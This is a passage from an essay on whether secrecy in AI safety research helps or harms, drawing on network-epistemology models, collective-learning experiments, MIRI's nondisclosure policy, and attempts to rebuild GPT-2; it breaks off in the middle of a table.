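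Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the two people next to them. A wheel is a cycle with one member everybody can see, and in a complete network everybody sees everybody. Over 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network got there much faster. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and again found that groups with fewer links were slower but more reliable.

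Unlucky results affect more people in a well-connected group. In a complete network of six people, about four times as many changed methods after disappointing results as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network.

If the old method is better, every network ends up using it, and having fewer links only wastes time. Zollman also recommended limiting information only if the network stays connected. Suppose six researchers never share anything. Anyone who starts with an estimate below one half will use the old method, learn nothing from it and never change their mind. The chance that all six start above one half is only 1 in 64, so the group will almost certainly never agree on the better method, even if one member has found overwhelming evidence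 for it. In a cycle, a neighbour sees that evidence, tries the method and produces results that the next neighbour can see.

### A narrow range of conditions

In Zollman's simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with other numbers. With six researchers who each made 1,000 attempts per round, the cycle's advantage fell to about 2% when the new method worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 53%. The advantage also shrank with more researchers or more data per researcher in each round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better method 100% of the time, compared with 99.12% for the complete network, but took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

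Fewer links therefore help only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and little difference between the methods. Changes in how researchers behave can even reverse the result. In a related model, complete networks did better once researchers often tried the method they thought was worse. Connected groups also did better when some members pushed a particular answer regardless of the evidence, which could matter when companies report on the safety of their own products. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a real community can't know in advance which of these situations it is in, because the difference between the methods is what it is trying to find out.

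Some alignment research probably falls within Zollman's range. Few people work on the theoretical questions, and experiments seldom settle them. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community with little data also has the greatest need for its members to use one another's data. They found that adding researchers or collecting more data per round always improved reliability with less delay than cutting links did. Where that isn't possible, they recommend that researchers sometimes test a method they don't currently favour. A funder could arrange this openly by paying one group to continue with an unpopular approach.

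Approaches can also be kept varied without secrecy. In *Better than best*, Wu simulated groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution from those better than their own, and found that these groups could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that scientists with extreme initial beliefs also keep a field varied, because they need a lot of evidence to change their minds. But if these scientists also see little of one another's work, the variety lasts indefinitely and they never agree.

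### Experiments with people

Experiments on networks have produced conflicting results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people solved a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Participants searched a hidden map for oil and could see where their neighbours had drilled and how much they had found. Sharing information improved average success compared with searching alone, because good solutions could spread. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slower ones, even on a kind of problem that should have favoured the slower ones. (In a 2025 survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman lists this study among those in which limiting information sometimes helps, but its abstract reports the opposite for the main comparison.)

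Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found that groups did better when information spread through them more slowly. They recruited 180 data scientists for eight trials. In each trial, two groups worked on the same statistical problem from the same starting points. One problem was to predict a large company's weekly sales by choosing among 14 variables, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could change one variable in their own model or copy somebody else's. Members of one group could see their group's four best models, and members of the other could see only their four neighbours' models.

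After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the groups with fewer links. By the end, though, the groups with fewer links had won all eight trials. Their best model was 20% better on average, and in four trials they found the best possible model, which no fully connected group did. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but people in the fully connected groups had all copied the same few decent models, so they were exploring the same small area.

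The rules favoured this outcome because the website undid any change that made a model worse, so participants could improve only in single steps or by copying. A researcher who can tolerate a few bad weeks while trying something new is less likely to get stuck. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, used simulations to reconcile the conflicting studies. Slow networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see, and fast networks did better when people followed what most others were doing. In a more recent simulation, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups whose members only copied often did worse than people working alone, while groups whose members combined their different skills did best when everyone was in contact with everyone else.

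Publishing a safety result may narrow the search if other researchers adopt the method and stop their own work. But it should help if they criticise the result or combine it with something they already know, as it did when the two groups behind inoculation prompting compared their results on mixed data.

Unlike these experiments, a field experiment that Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani reported in 2015 tested a policy of keeping results secret until work was finished. They asked 733 people to write software for a real problem in computational biology that involved analysing immune system genes, and offered prizes for the best solutions. In some groups, participants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while in others the solutions stayed secret until the end.

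| | Solutions visible during the contest | Solutions visible only afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation and effort | Lower | Higher |
| Average quality | Higher | Lower, with a wider spread |
| Range of approaches | Narrower | Wider |

Early disclosure produced better software on average with less work, as people who call duplication wasteful would predict. But it also made participants' choices more alike. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (2023) describes a similar but modest pattern: teams with fewer interactions did better at innovating, while teams with more did better at refining their work.

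The contest used a clear score and ended soon, so it favoured people who improved an approach that already worked. The wider range of approaches might be worth more in a field with no agreed score. Seeing others' results may also reduce effort less in safety research, because a contestant who sees a rival's excellent entry may give up on the prize, but a safety researcher who mainly wants the problem solved has less reason to stop.

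### MIRI's closed rooms

Nate Soares gave a different reason for thinking that secrecy widens research. In Zollman's model, other people's results draw researchers away from their own approaches, whereas Soares was concerned about the effect of an audience. According to MIRI, worry about speeding up AI kept many of its researchers away from whole lines of thought, and Soares believed these might include most of the deep ideas they were looking for. He also thought that isolated researchers can develop a new way of looking at a problem without constantly translating it into terms that others use.

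MIRI's policy did little to create the kind of separation that helps in Zollman's model. Its researchers could still read everything other groups published, so outside results could influence them as much as before. The policy was also partly meant to let colleagues within MIRI share ideas freely, which brings the group closer to a complete network. If Zollman is right, such a group may settle on one approach too early. The policy kept MIRI's ideas from outsiders, so any variety it protected in this way was among outside researchers.

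MIRI's new programme took an unusual approach, looking for foundations for AI other than gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. But MIRI had already chosen unusual problems, such as logical induction, when it still published most of its work. Its researchers already had strong views that differed from those of most of the field, and in Zollman's later model such views are enough to keep a group different without secrecy.

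If closed rooms do help people think freely, the secrecy doesn't have to be permanent. MIRI defined a closed retreat as one where participants knew that nothing would get out "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support". The reported benefit therefore came from rooms whose results could be released later. Participants needed to know that nobody would publish their ideas without asking them. An automatic release after six months might make them somewhat more guarded again, but a review where they could object probably wouldn't.

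MIRI didn't defend permanent secrecy, and Soares wrote that it would eventually have to release its findings for them to be useful. He argued for long delays because of information hazard, since it can take a long time to see where an insight leads. Somebody who accepts that danger may have good reason to wait ten years, but a concern for free thinking alone only justifies waiting until the thinking is finished.

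Soares also said that the people who wrote the logical induction paper understood the subject better afterward. A closed group that never writes for outsiders may lose some of this benefit.

### Researchers who don't combine their efforts

In a 2023 forum post, Soares wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that people with the vision to open up a promising direction go off in a new one. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's research programmes don't help each other, and adding John Wentworth speeds up neither. Soares thought this was healthy and that new fields often develop this way.

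The researchers he named had been publishing and arguing with one another for years. If they still went in different directions, openness hadn't made them all follow the same lead, and secrecy wasn't necessary to keep their work diverse. One could still read their differences as support for secrecy, since people who gain little from each other's results lose little when those results stay hidden. Wentworth's view that he and Christiano were working on basically the same problem is compatible with their having gone in different directions, because two people can use different methods on the same problem.

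Soares was describing a few leading theorists, though. Researchers who run experiments on language models do seem to follow one another. They use the same few models and soon try variations on a successful technique, as they did with inoculation prompting. But a team can often test a new training method in days, and a good method may have a large effect. Rosenstock and colleagues found that under these conditions, the number of links between a group's members hardly affects whether the group finds the right answer. In theoretical work, where a misleading early result could do lasting harm, the leading researchers don't seem to copy each other much. So the case for secrecy as a protection against copying looks fairly weak in both areas. It is strongest for experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret, such as tests of whether a safety method still works on much larger models.

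### Separating first and comparing later

Zollman's four medical researchers also illustrate the difference between a delay and permanent secrecy. Suppose again that the new treatment is better and that each trial has a 60% chance of favouring it. The researchers can share their results after every round, share them all after two rounds, or never share them.

| When they share | Chance that all four prefer the old treatment after two rounds | Can the two doubters ever change their minds? |
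| --- | --- | --- |
| After every round | 25% | Yes |
| After two rounds | 10% | Yes |
| Never | 6% | No |

Delaying the sharing of results provides most of the protection against giving up on the new treatment too early, because the most optimistic researcher runs a second trial even if her first one disappoints her. Never sharing makes it only slightly more likely that somebody still believes in the treatment, and it does a lot of harm to patients. Under permanent secrecy, the two researchers who began with doubts never try the new treatment, whatever their colleagues find, and there is a 40% chance that the less confident of the other two gives up on it for good after a single bad trial. The patients of everyone who stays with the old treatment get worse care.

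The gain from waiting also depends on how reliable the trials are. If each trial favoured the better treatment 90% of the time, there would be only a 1% chance that the first two both favoured the worse one and misled everybody, so waiting would rarely prevent a mistake.

In both experiments that favoured separation, people could eventually use what others had found. Brackbill and Centola's data scientists could always see their neighbours' models. In the trial Brackbill and Centola describe most fully, every member of the group with fewer links ended up with a better model than anyone in the fully connected group. Boudreau and Lakhani's participants saw the other solutions after the contest. If they hadn't, the wider range of approaches would still have existed, but no participant could have compared them or combined the best parts.

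In its closed programme, MIRI tried something that few others were trying, but a critic found in 2022 that it hadn't given a detailed account of its failures. Without that account, outsiders can't compare MIRI's approach with their own or notice any idea that MIRI abandoned too soon.

Long publication delays also add up when one insight depends on another. Soares expected that some confusions about alignment could not be resolved until others had been. Suppose a second insight depends on a first, and a third depends on the second. If a different group finds each one and waits two years to publish it, everyone else gets the third insight six years later than they would have with immediate publication. If each group waited three months, the delay would be nine months.

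To get the benefits of separation, a field could therefore agree that groups will work without seeing each other's results until a set date, when they all publish what they found, including the approaches that failed. An embargo of several months, like the one reported at Google DeepMind, could give other groups enough time to develop their own ideas, although DeepMind's reasons for it seem to have been commercial. Groups with hazardous results could compare them in private.

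## The view that rediscovery trains researchers

Some people count training as a benefit of rediscovery, whether or not the result is new or important. A researcher who spends a year finding something that a company already knows may add little to public knowledge, but she gets a year's practice at picking an approach, working out why it failed and trying another. She wouldn't get that practice from reading the same result in an afternoon.

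### Knowledge that grows back

Among alignment researchers, the idea goes back at least to the essays and stories that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 and 2008. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposed testing whether people understand a belief by asking whether they could work it out again if they forgot it. A person who has only heard that light is waves fails the test, because she would have to ask a physicist again. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he forgot every proof of it, but he was less sure he would notice there was anything to prove if he forgot the theorem too.

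His main example in *Truly Part of You* is a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and removes one whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who follows the rule without understanding it won't know what to do if he drops in an extra pebble by accident. A developer who has copied a safety method from a paper may be just as stuck when her model differs from the one in the paper.

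Readers of the essay disagreed about how far to take this. One noticed as a child that 9 × 8 is 70 + 2 and that the same pattern works for every one-digit number, so he never memorised his nines. He was still slower with them as an adult. Another taught himself mathematics up to calculus, making sure he understood every proof. He could always solve the problems afterward, but he doubted he could have invented any of the proofs. His experience suggests that careful reading can teach people to use a result, and that discovering results is a separate skill.

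But Yudkowsky argues in the essay for studying hard, not for secrecy. When an idea comes from somebody else, he advises readers to "make sure it comes from inside as well". A reader can do that with a published proof by closing the paper and trying to rebuild the proof.

### Students of a secret science

Yudkowsky came closer to defending secrecy in 2008. *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* imagines a world that hides its scientific knowledge so that more people will want to study it. In *The Failures of Eld Science*, a short story from that May, a teacher in a secret society asks five students why the physicists of an earlier age misunderstood quantum mechanics for thirty years. One student, Brennan, answers that the physicists had never practised. They published every solution, so really confusing problems were "in extremely rare supply, and used up the moment they were solved", and a physicist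 might face only one in a lifetime.

In a sequel, Yudkowsky's *Class Project* (2008), the same teacher gives the students one month to find the correct theory of quantum gravity. He has told them about quantum mechanics and general relativity, which he calls the limit of public knowledge. One student urges the others to pretend that earlier science never existed. The story ends when somebody has an idea, so readers never learn whether the method works. The story is also fiction, and a LessWrong user who had once expected real people to do something comparable later admitted that they had not come close.

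In the story, the teacher knows things the public doesn't, and he will judge the students' theory. An outsider who rediscovers a company's result has no such teacher. The company may not know she exists, and if it does, it can't correct her without giving away what it is hiding.

A commenter on the first story worried that modern readers have already heard too many answers. Nobody who went to school can discover evolution for themselves. Others suggested practising on invented worlds, or on bigger versions of Zendo, a game in which one player makes up a rule and tells the others which arrangements of pieces obey it. The commenter thought this was better than nothing but less useful than real science. His worry applies less to AI safety, where most results are recent and obscure enough that a newcomer can easily avoid learning them until she has tried the problem herself.

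### The fixed point exercises

MIRI's Scott Garrabrant turned the idea into a course. In November 2018, the month MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, he published *Fixed Points*, a set of about 30 mathematical exercises. They aren't safety research, but MIRI recommended them to people who wanted to join its theoretical programme as a good place to start developing intuitions.

Reading a theorem is a quick way to learn its conditions, but a learner who rediscovers it may also see why they are there. One example is Stefan Banach's well-known theorem about fixed points, which are inputs that a function leaves unchanged. The fixed point of *f*(*x*) = *x*/2 + 1 is 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2. A learner who starts at 0 and applies the function repeatedly gets 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. She might guess that this always works. If she then tries *f*(*x*) = 2*x* − 2, whose fixed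 point is also 2, she gets −2, −6, −14 and keeps moving further from 2. Comparing the two, she may see that the method works when the function brings points closer together, which is the condition in Banach's theorem.

MIRI's own work relies on fixed point theorems. According to Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018), one is needed to construct the reasoners described in the theory of logical induction, and another kind of fixed point underlies the obstacle to self-trust that Nate Soares worked on. Garrabrant published the discussion a week after the first exercises and opened it with a warning that reading it first would "significantly reduce the value" of doing them. Readers who posted solutions had to hide them behind a spoiler marker.

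Garrabrant agreed that seeing an answer too early spoils the training, so he asked people not to look until they had finished. They could then compare their work with the answer right away.

Hiding the answer doesn't guarantee that an exercise will work. Thomas Kwa, a member of a small research team that Soares advised, recalled an exercise about free will. A driver passes a cliff and feels that she could have swerved off it, but if the universe is deterministic, she couldn't have. The team was meant to explore this conflict. It looked to Kwa like a confusion about the word "could", and he said the hardest part was having the conflicting intuitions at all. Yudkowsky had published an answer years earlier, but keeping it secret would not have made Kwa more puzzled.

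### Rebuilding GPT-2

The best-documented attempts by newcomers to rebuild something an AI company was withholding date from 2019. They were attempts to rebuild a model, not a safety result, so they are evidence about what people learn from reconstruction but not about the value of any withheld safety finding.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It was worried about misuse, so it published a paper but released only a version with 117 million. According to *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

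Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to build the full model that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says he had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He had never used Google's specialised chips or a transformer, the kind of network GPT-2 is. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google let him use its chips for free. The final training took around a week.

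Leahy at first wrongly believed he had roughly matched GPT-2, and planned to release his model on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. In *Addendum*, he reports scores on three collections of text, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better.

| Text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

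He doubted that his model generated text even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had let training data leak into his tests and used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. OpenAI helped him establish how weak the model was. He then thought he knew what had gone wrong in training and that it would be easy to fix, but he chose not to continue and did not release the model.

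Leahy learned a lot, and said so, but he thanked the people who had argued with him about the release and wrote that he could never have done it alone. Some of the struggle also taught him little about language models. For example, he lost hours to a crash before discovering that a feature described in Google's documentation did not exist.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did better that August. They had no experience of language modelling either. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reports scores similar to GPT-2's on most collections of text. They released their model and the collection of web text they had assembled to train it. They tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with questions and failed. But unlike Leahy, they could adapt the published code of Grover, a similar model,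 and they hardly changed its settings. The more successful reconstruction therefore relied more on other people's published work.

Both teams could compare their models with OpenAI's because OpenAI had published GPT-2's scores. Someone trying to rediscover a withheld safety result usually has no such scores, and Leahy's mistake shows how easily they could wrongly think they have succeeded.

#### The link to EleutherAI

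In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, which later helped produce the open study of filtering dangerous biology from training data. EleutherAI says it began as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, in the open. Most of the early members were software engineers and hobbyists, not academic specialists. If Leahy's work on GPT-2 led to EleutherAI's founding, it was very productive training.

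The documented link between Leahy's GPT-2 attempt and EleutherAI is mostly equipment. EleutherAI's history of its first year says that Leahy still had access to Google's chips because of his "GPT-2 misadventures". The Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* adds that EleutherAI began when Leahy joked about giving OpenAI a run for its money "like the good ol' days", which may refer to GPT-2. The earlier attempt probably also gave him skill and confidence, but a student willing to spend 200 hours rebuilding a language model would probably have learned a good deal from any hard project.

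#### After the release

People have continued to rebuild GPT-2 since OpenAI released it, and the exercise has become more useful because they can test their models against the original. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) describes an amateur's attempt to rebuild the smallest version, using an open collection of web text like the one Gokaslan and Cohen assembled. The new model matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but not on LAMBADA or WikiText, so its builder knew where it had fallen short.

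The exercise also costs far less now. In a January 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. He could beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests with three hours of training that cost about $73.

### What education researchers have measured

Education researchers have compared learning by discovery with learning by instruction in hundreds of experiments. Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined 164 studies in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011). Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) to examine whether students should try a problem before or after a teacher explains the idea behind it. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

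| Comparison | Which did better | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery without help, or explicit teaching | Explicit teaching | 0.38 |
| Discovery with help, or other kinds of teaching | Discovery with help | 0.30 |
| Trying the problem first, or instruction first | Trying the problem first | 0.36 |

A difference of 0.38 means that the average student who was taught explicitly did better than about 65% of the students who had to find things out alone. In Alfieri's second comparison, help included feedback, worked examples and prompts for students to explain their reasoning. Students seem to learn well by discovery only when somebody guides them.

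Sinha and Kapur's result is the best support for the training argument, because their students struggled first and often failed. However, the students were then given a lesson. In Kapur's version, which he calls "productive failure", the teacher compares the students' attempts with the standard solution so that they see what theirs lacked. The advantage was larger, up to 0.58, in studies that followed this design closely. Someone who rediscovers a withheld result also struggles, but gets no such lesson afterwards.

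A researcher may get feedback from other sources. A mathematician can check her own proof, and reviewers can criticise a paper. Experiments also give some feedback, since code that doesn't run is obviously wrong. But an experiment can run without errors and still mislead, as Leahy's tests did, and then having somebody else's answer to compare against helps a great deal.

Sinha and Kapur also found that students learned general skills, as opposed to particular concepts, better when instruction came first. This counts against the case for rediscovery as training, because its defenders mostly claim that it teaches a general skill, the ability to make progress on a confusing problem. However, the students in these studies were learning established material over hours or weeks. None of the experiments tested whether a year of unaided research makes someone a better researcher, and a doctoral student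 may need less guidance than a schoolchild.

### An exercise does not need a secret

A critic can accept that deriving results is excellent training but object that this doesn't justify withholding them, because a learner can get the same training from a published result by trying the problem before reading the answer.

Courses in AI safety already work this way. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training programme in London, has its students write a small transformer from scratch and then reproduce findings from published papers. One exercise follows a 2022 paper on how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Students trace which parts of the network identify Mary as the answer. The course supplies tests for their code and written solutions that stay hidden until opened. The exercise is possible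 only because the researchers published their findings and OpenAI released the model.

Suppose again that finding a result takes twelve months and learning it from a paper takes one. A trainee who works on each problem for two months and then spends a month learning the published answer can attempt four problems in a year and find out each time what she missed. If she spends the year rediscovering one withheld result, she attempts one problem and has no answer to compare with hers.

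Defenders might reply that an exercise can't teach people to cope with not knowing whether a solution exists. Brennan makes this point in the story when he says the old physicists had never felt "the dismay of not knowing". Two months may also be too short to learn to persist when nothing is working, and it is tempting to look up the answer during a bad week.

But a trainee who needs that experience can work on a problem that nobody has solved. Brennan's argument works only if such problems are scarce. In AI safety they seem plentiful, if Wen and colleagues are right about the shortage of researchers. Working on an unsolved problem feels the same to her as working on one that a company has secretly solved, and if she succeeds, she also produces something new. The secretly solved problem has the small advantage that a solution certainly exists, so her year is less likely to end in failure.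 But only someone who knows the secret can steer her towards it for that reason.

An organisation could use its withheld results to train its own researchers. MIRI could have given new recruits a problem it had already solved, let them struggle and then shown them the solution, as the teacher in Yudkowsky's stories might. That would be good training, but only for people inside the organisation. A published problem that the recruits had not yet read about would work just as well.

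### People who are put off trying

Secrecy can also discourage people from doing the work that would train them. The LessWrong contributor who complained about MIRI's unexplained failures described a team whose members each play one region of the brain, a deliberately silly example of an idea that people might keep to themselves. He asked how he could know that MIRI hadn't secretly tried it and failed. A newcomer who drops an idea for this reason loses the practice of finding out why it fails.

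He also thought Yudkowsky's praise of Einstein might make people afraid to offer small contributions. In *Class Project*, the teacher tells his students they must aim to do better than Einstein or not bother. Some readers may find that inspiring, but others may conclude they aren't good enough to start. This also matters for recruitment. In 2018 MIRI said it generally hired its theorists from people it had met through public forums, local groups, visits and summer programmes, so newcomers had to show their thinking in public to be noticed.

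Confidentiality can also hold back people who have already joined. In a 2023 discussion of the project that Soares advised, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that he had heard of MIRI's confidentiality norms being "fairly paralyzing for some people in important ways". Kwa, who had worked under a confidentiality agreement, thought his team should have shared more. Soares replied that the agreement had let the project's leader decide what to share, but conceded that he might not have made this clear to the rest of the team. People may therefore have felt more restricted than they were.

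These are personal accounts, and the remark about paralysis is second-hand. They don't show how many people gave up an idea or how good the ideas were. Some who stayed also felt they had benefited. Kwa, for example, wrote that he had much better ideas than a year before, although he couldn't tell how much of that came from Soares's way of thinking. He had learned by working closely with colleagues and an adviser, which an outsider rediscovering their results alone could not do.

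## The view that little of value was withheld

Some people think outsiders lost little when AI safety results were withheld, because most of those results were minor, unfinished or wrong. The best evidence for this view comes from MIRI, whose leaders gave up on their main secret project. If the view is right, secrecy did less harm than its critics suppose, but rediscovery would also be less worthwhile, since someone could spend a year reaching a trivial result.

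### MIRI's verdict on its own work

In 2018 Nate Soares thought most scientists could skip MIRI's equivalent of Faraday's notebooks and wait for the equations. He had some evidence from MIRI's published work. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why it had written them. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering.

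The comparison with Faraday supports secrecy less than it seems to. Faraday published his main findings in a long series of papers from 1831 onward, and Maxwell read them before he read any mathematics on the subject. Only Faraday's private diary stayed unpublished until the 1930s. Most scientists may have gained little from Faraday's rough account of his ideas, but Maxwell could learn a great deal from it because Faraday hadn't waited for the equations. Soares was willing to share early work with a trustworthy project that asked for it, but an unknown researcher who could have built on it as Maxwell did would not have known what to ask for.

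MIRI's new research never reached the stage of equations. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected it to end soon. Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

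This verdict falls short of calling the research worthless. MIRI stopped partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon Soares thought powerful AI might arrive. He still had some hope for the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the research. The verdict also covered only the directions MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI had many smaller programmes, most of them also secret, and warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

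A later remark is only weak evidence of a second failure, because it may refer to the same one. During a MIRI fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), a reader asked which past projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, replied that the "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project by many people on a speculative idea, but didn't name it. He may well have meant the programme that Soares had given up on, because MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. However, MIRI dates that programme to 2017–2020, so he could have meant the rescue effort or something else that ran into 2021.

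Sabien counted MIRI's theoretical work on agents, much of which it published, as a clear success, partly because other researchers had taken up the ideas. Researchers can't take up ideas they never see, so his judgment is only weak evidence that MIRI released its good ideas and kept the bad ones.

For the large AI companies, the case rests mainly on a guess in the closed-door post that most unpublished safety work is a small improvement or not worth the time to write up. This is plausible, since a team that made a major discovery would probably find a few weeks to describe it. But a paper might be much more useful to other people than to the team that has to write it.

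### A year under confidentiality

In the LessWrong dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa describes working under these rules on a project that ran from September 2022 to September 2023, well after MIRI had given up on its earlier programme. The team grew from three people to six, and Soares advised them about four hours a day, one week in every six. The team started with the "sharp left turn", Soares's hypothesis that an AI's abilities may extend to new situations where its good behaviour doesn't, and later tried to understand goal-directed thinking in general.

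Soares and Yudkowsky were supposed to have a way of thinking that would help people make AI both safer and more capable. The reason for the secrecy was a fear that if Kwa's team talked about its work, other alignment researchers might pick up this way of thinking, and it might then spread to OpenAI, where it would speed up the development of AI.

Kwa said the team could share its own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. Soares later said that the decision had belonged to the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, and Kwa added that Soares had insisted on secrecy in only a couple of cases. Either way, the team's members found it hard to separate their ideas from his, because the project was meant to teach them how Soares thought. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas had come from which others. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them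 from sharing.

Kwa came to think that the evidence for the danger had been too weak and that the team "should have shared more". He reasoned that because they were stuck, their ideas were probably not very dangerous and advice would have been more valuable to them. He also thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so they could have worked in public until their results began to look impressive. Near the end, they talked to the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left.

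When a reader said it was extraordinary to believe that the team's way of thinking could spread and make AI more capable, Kwa gave very rough estimates. He thought it had a 15% chance of being useful for that purpose. If it was useful, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to many people but didn't publish. Together, these estimates put the overall risk at about 2.5% to 7.5%. Earlier, when he was more confident in the methods, he would have said 7% to 22.5%.

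On the later figures, talking freely would have raised the chance of a harmful leak by about five percentage points, since 0.15 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.0525. In the other 85% of cases the ideas were no use to anyone building AI, so sharing them would have done no harm and might have brought useful criticism sooner. If that criticism would have saved the team 12 researcher-months, the expected saving is 0.85 × 12 = 10.2 researcher-months. Sharing is then worthwhile unless a leak would do harm equivalent to losing more than about 194 researcher-months (10.2/0.0525). Someone who thinks faster AI development could lead to human extinction might put the harm far above that, while someone who thinks a leak would save OpenAI a few days might put it far below. Kwa and Soares could therefore agree on the probabilities and still disagree about the policy.

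Kwa's colleagues had mixed views. Jeremy Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, but he thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. One of his better exercises, a simplified model of an agent, led the team to problems that had motivated MIRI's published work on logical induction. He said this helped him think clearly but produced nothing new to other people. Peter Barnett was also disappointed with the results, but he gained an understanding of the alignment problem that he doubted anyone could get from MIRI's public writing. If he is right, the most valuable thing the team withheld was a way of thinking, which would be hard to write up or for an outsider to rediscover.

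Soares replied that the dialogue left out some context. Hebbar had asked him to mentor the team, and Soares had been happy to offer money but reluctant to give much time, so they had settled on occasional meetings. He also objected to the suggestion that he was confident his ideas were dangerous. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI, but he said this was very different from believing that any particular one would work, since "most ideas don't work."

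### Dangerous and probably worthless

Soares's reply shows how a result can be too dangerous to publish even though nobody lost much by not seeing it. Suppose a group has 100 untested ideas, each with a 2% chance of working. An idea that works would greatly help both safety researchers and people trying to build more powerful AI, while the others would help nobody. Any one idea is almost certainly worthless, but there is an 87% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, if their chances are independent). The group can't tell which ideas work, so it keeps them all secret.

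In this example, the collection of withheld ideas is probably valuable, even though nearly every idea in it has little value. The claim that little of value was withheld becomes true of the collection only once the group learns that all the ideas have failed. But then none of them is dangerous either, so the group no longer has that reason to keep them secret.

MIRI could say it hasn't reached that point. If its programme failed because of poor execution, the theory might still be sound, and a group with more engineers might make it work, with good or bad results. That would be a reason to remain cautious. But anyone who makes this argument can't also say that outsiders lost nothing, because a theory that might still work could be valuable to them.

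An idea's value to safety and its danger don't always go together. An idea may fail as a safety method but still help someone build a more capable system, and safety researchers lose little if it is hidden. Soares's example of interval arithmetic is the opposite case, useful for safety and harmless to publish. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a LessWrong essay against this kind of secrecy, argues that such clear cases are unusual, because researchers can't learn how to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build one at all. If they avoid everything that might speed up AI, they will avoid the work most likely to make progress. On this view, results that people withhold as hazardous should be more valuable than average.

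A commenter on the essay defended withholding an idea that is "big if true" and that anyone building powerful AI would have to discover along the way. He thinks somebody else will eventually publish it if it is true, leaving him free to discuss it openly, and that little is lost if it is false.

This defence depends on rediscovery, because the commenter is waiting for somebody else to find the idea and release it. Safety researchers outside his circle can therefore start work on it only when the people building AI already have it. If the idea is false, nobody may ever report that, so several people could each spend months trying it. The commenter admitted that he never knew whether he was making the right decisions, though he preferred to decide case by case.

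### What a failed project tells other people

A failed project can be valuable to others if they learn from it which approaches to avoid. How much they can learn depends on why it failed, which Soares didn't know.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory behind MIRI's programme is sound. A project based on an unsound theory will certainly fail. A project based on a sound theory may also fail if the team makes mistakes or runs out of time. The table shows how she should revise her estimate by Bayes' rule, depending on what she learns about the work.

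| What she learns | Chance of failure if the theory is sound | Her new estimate that it is sound |
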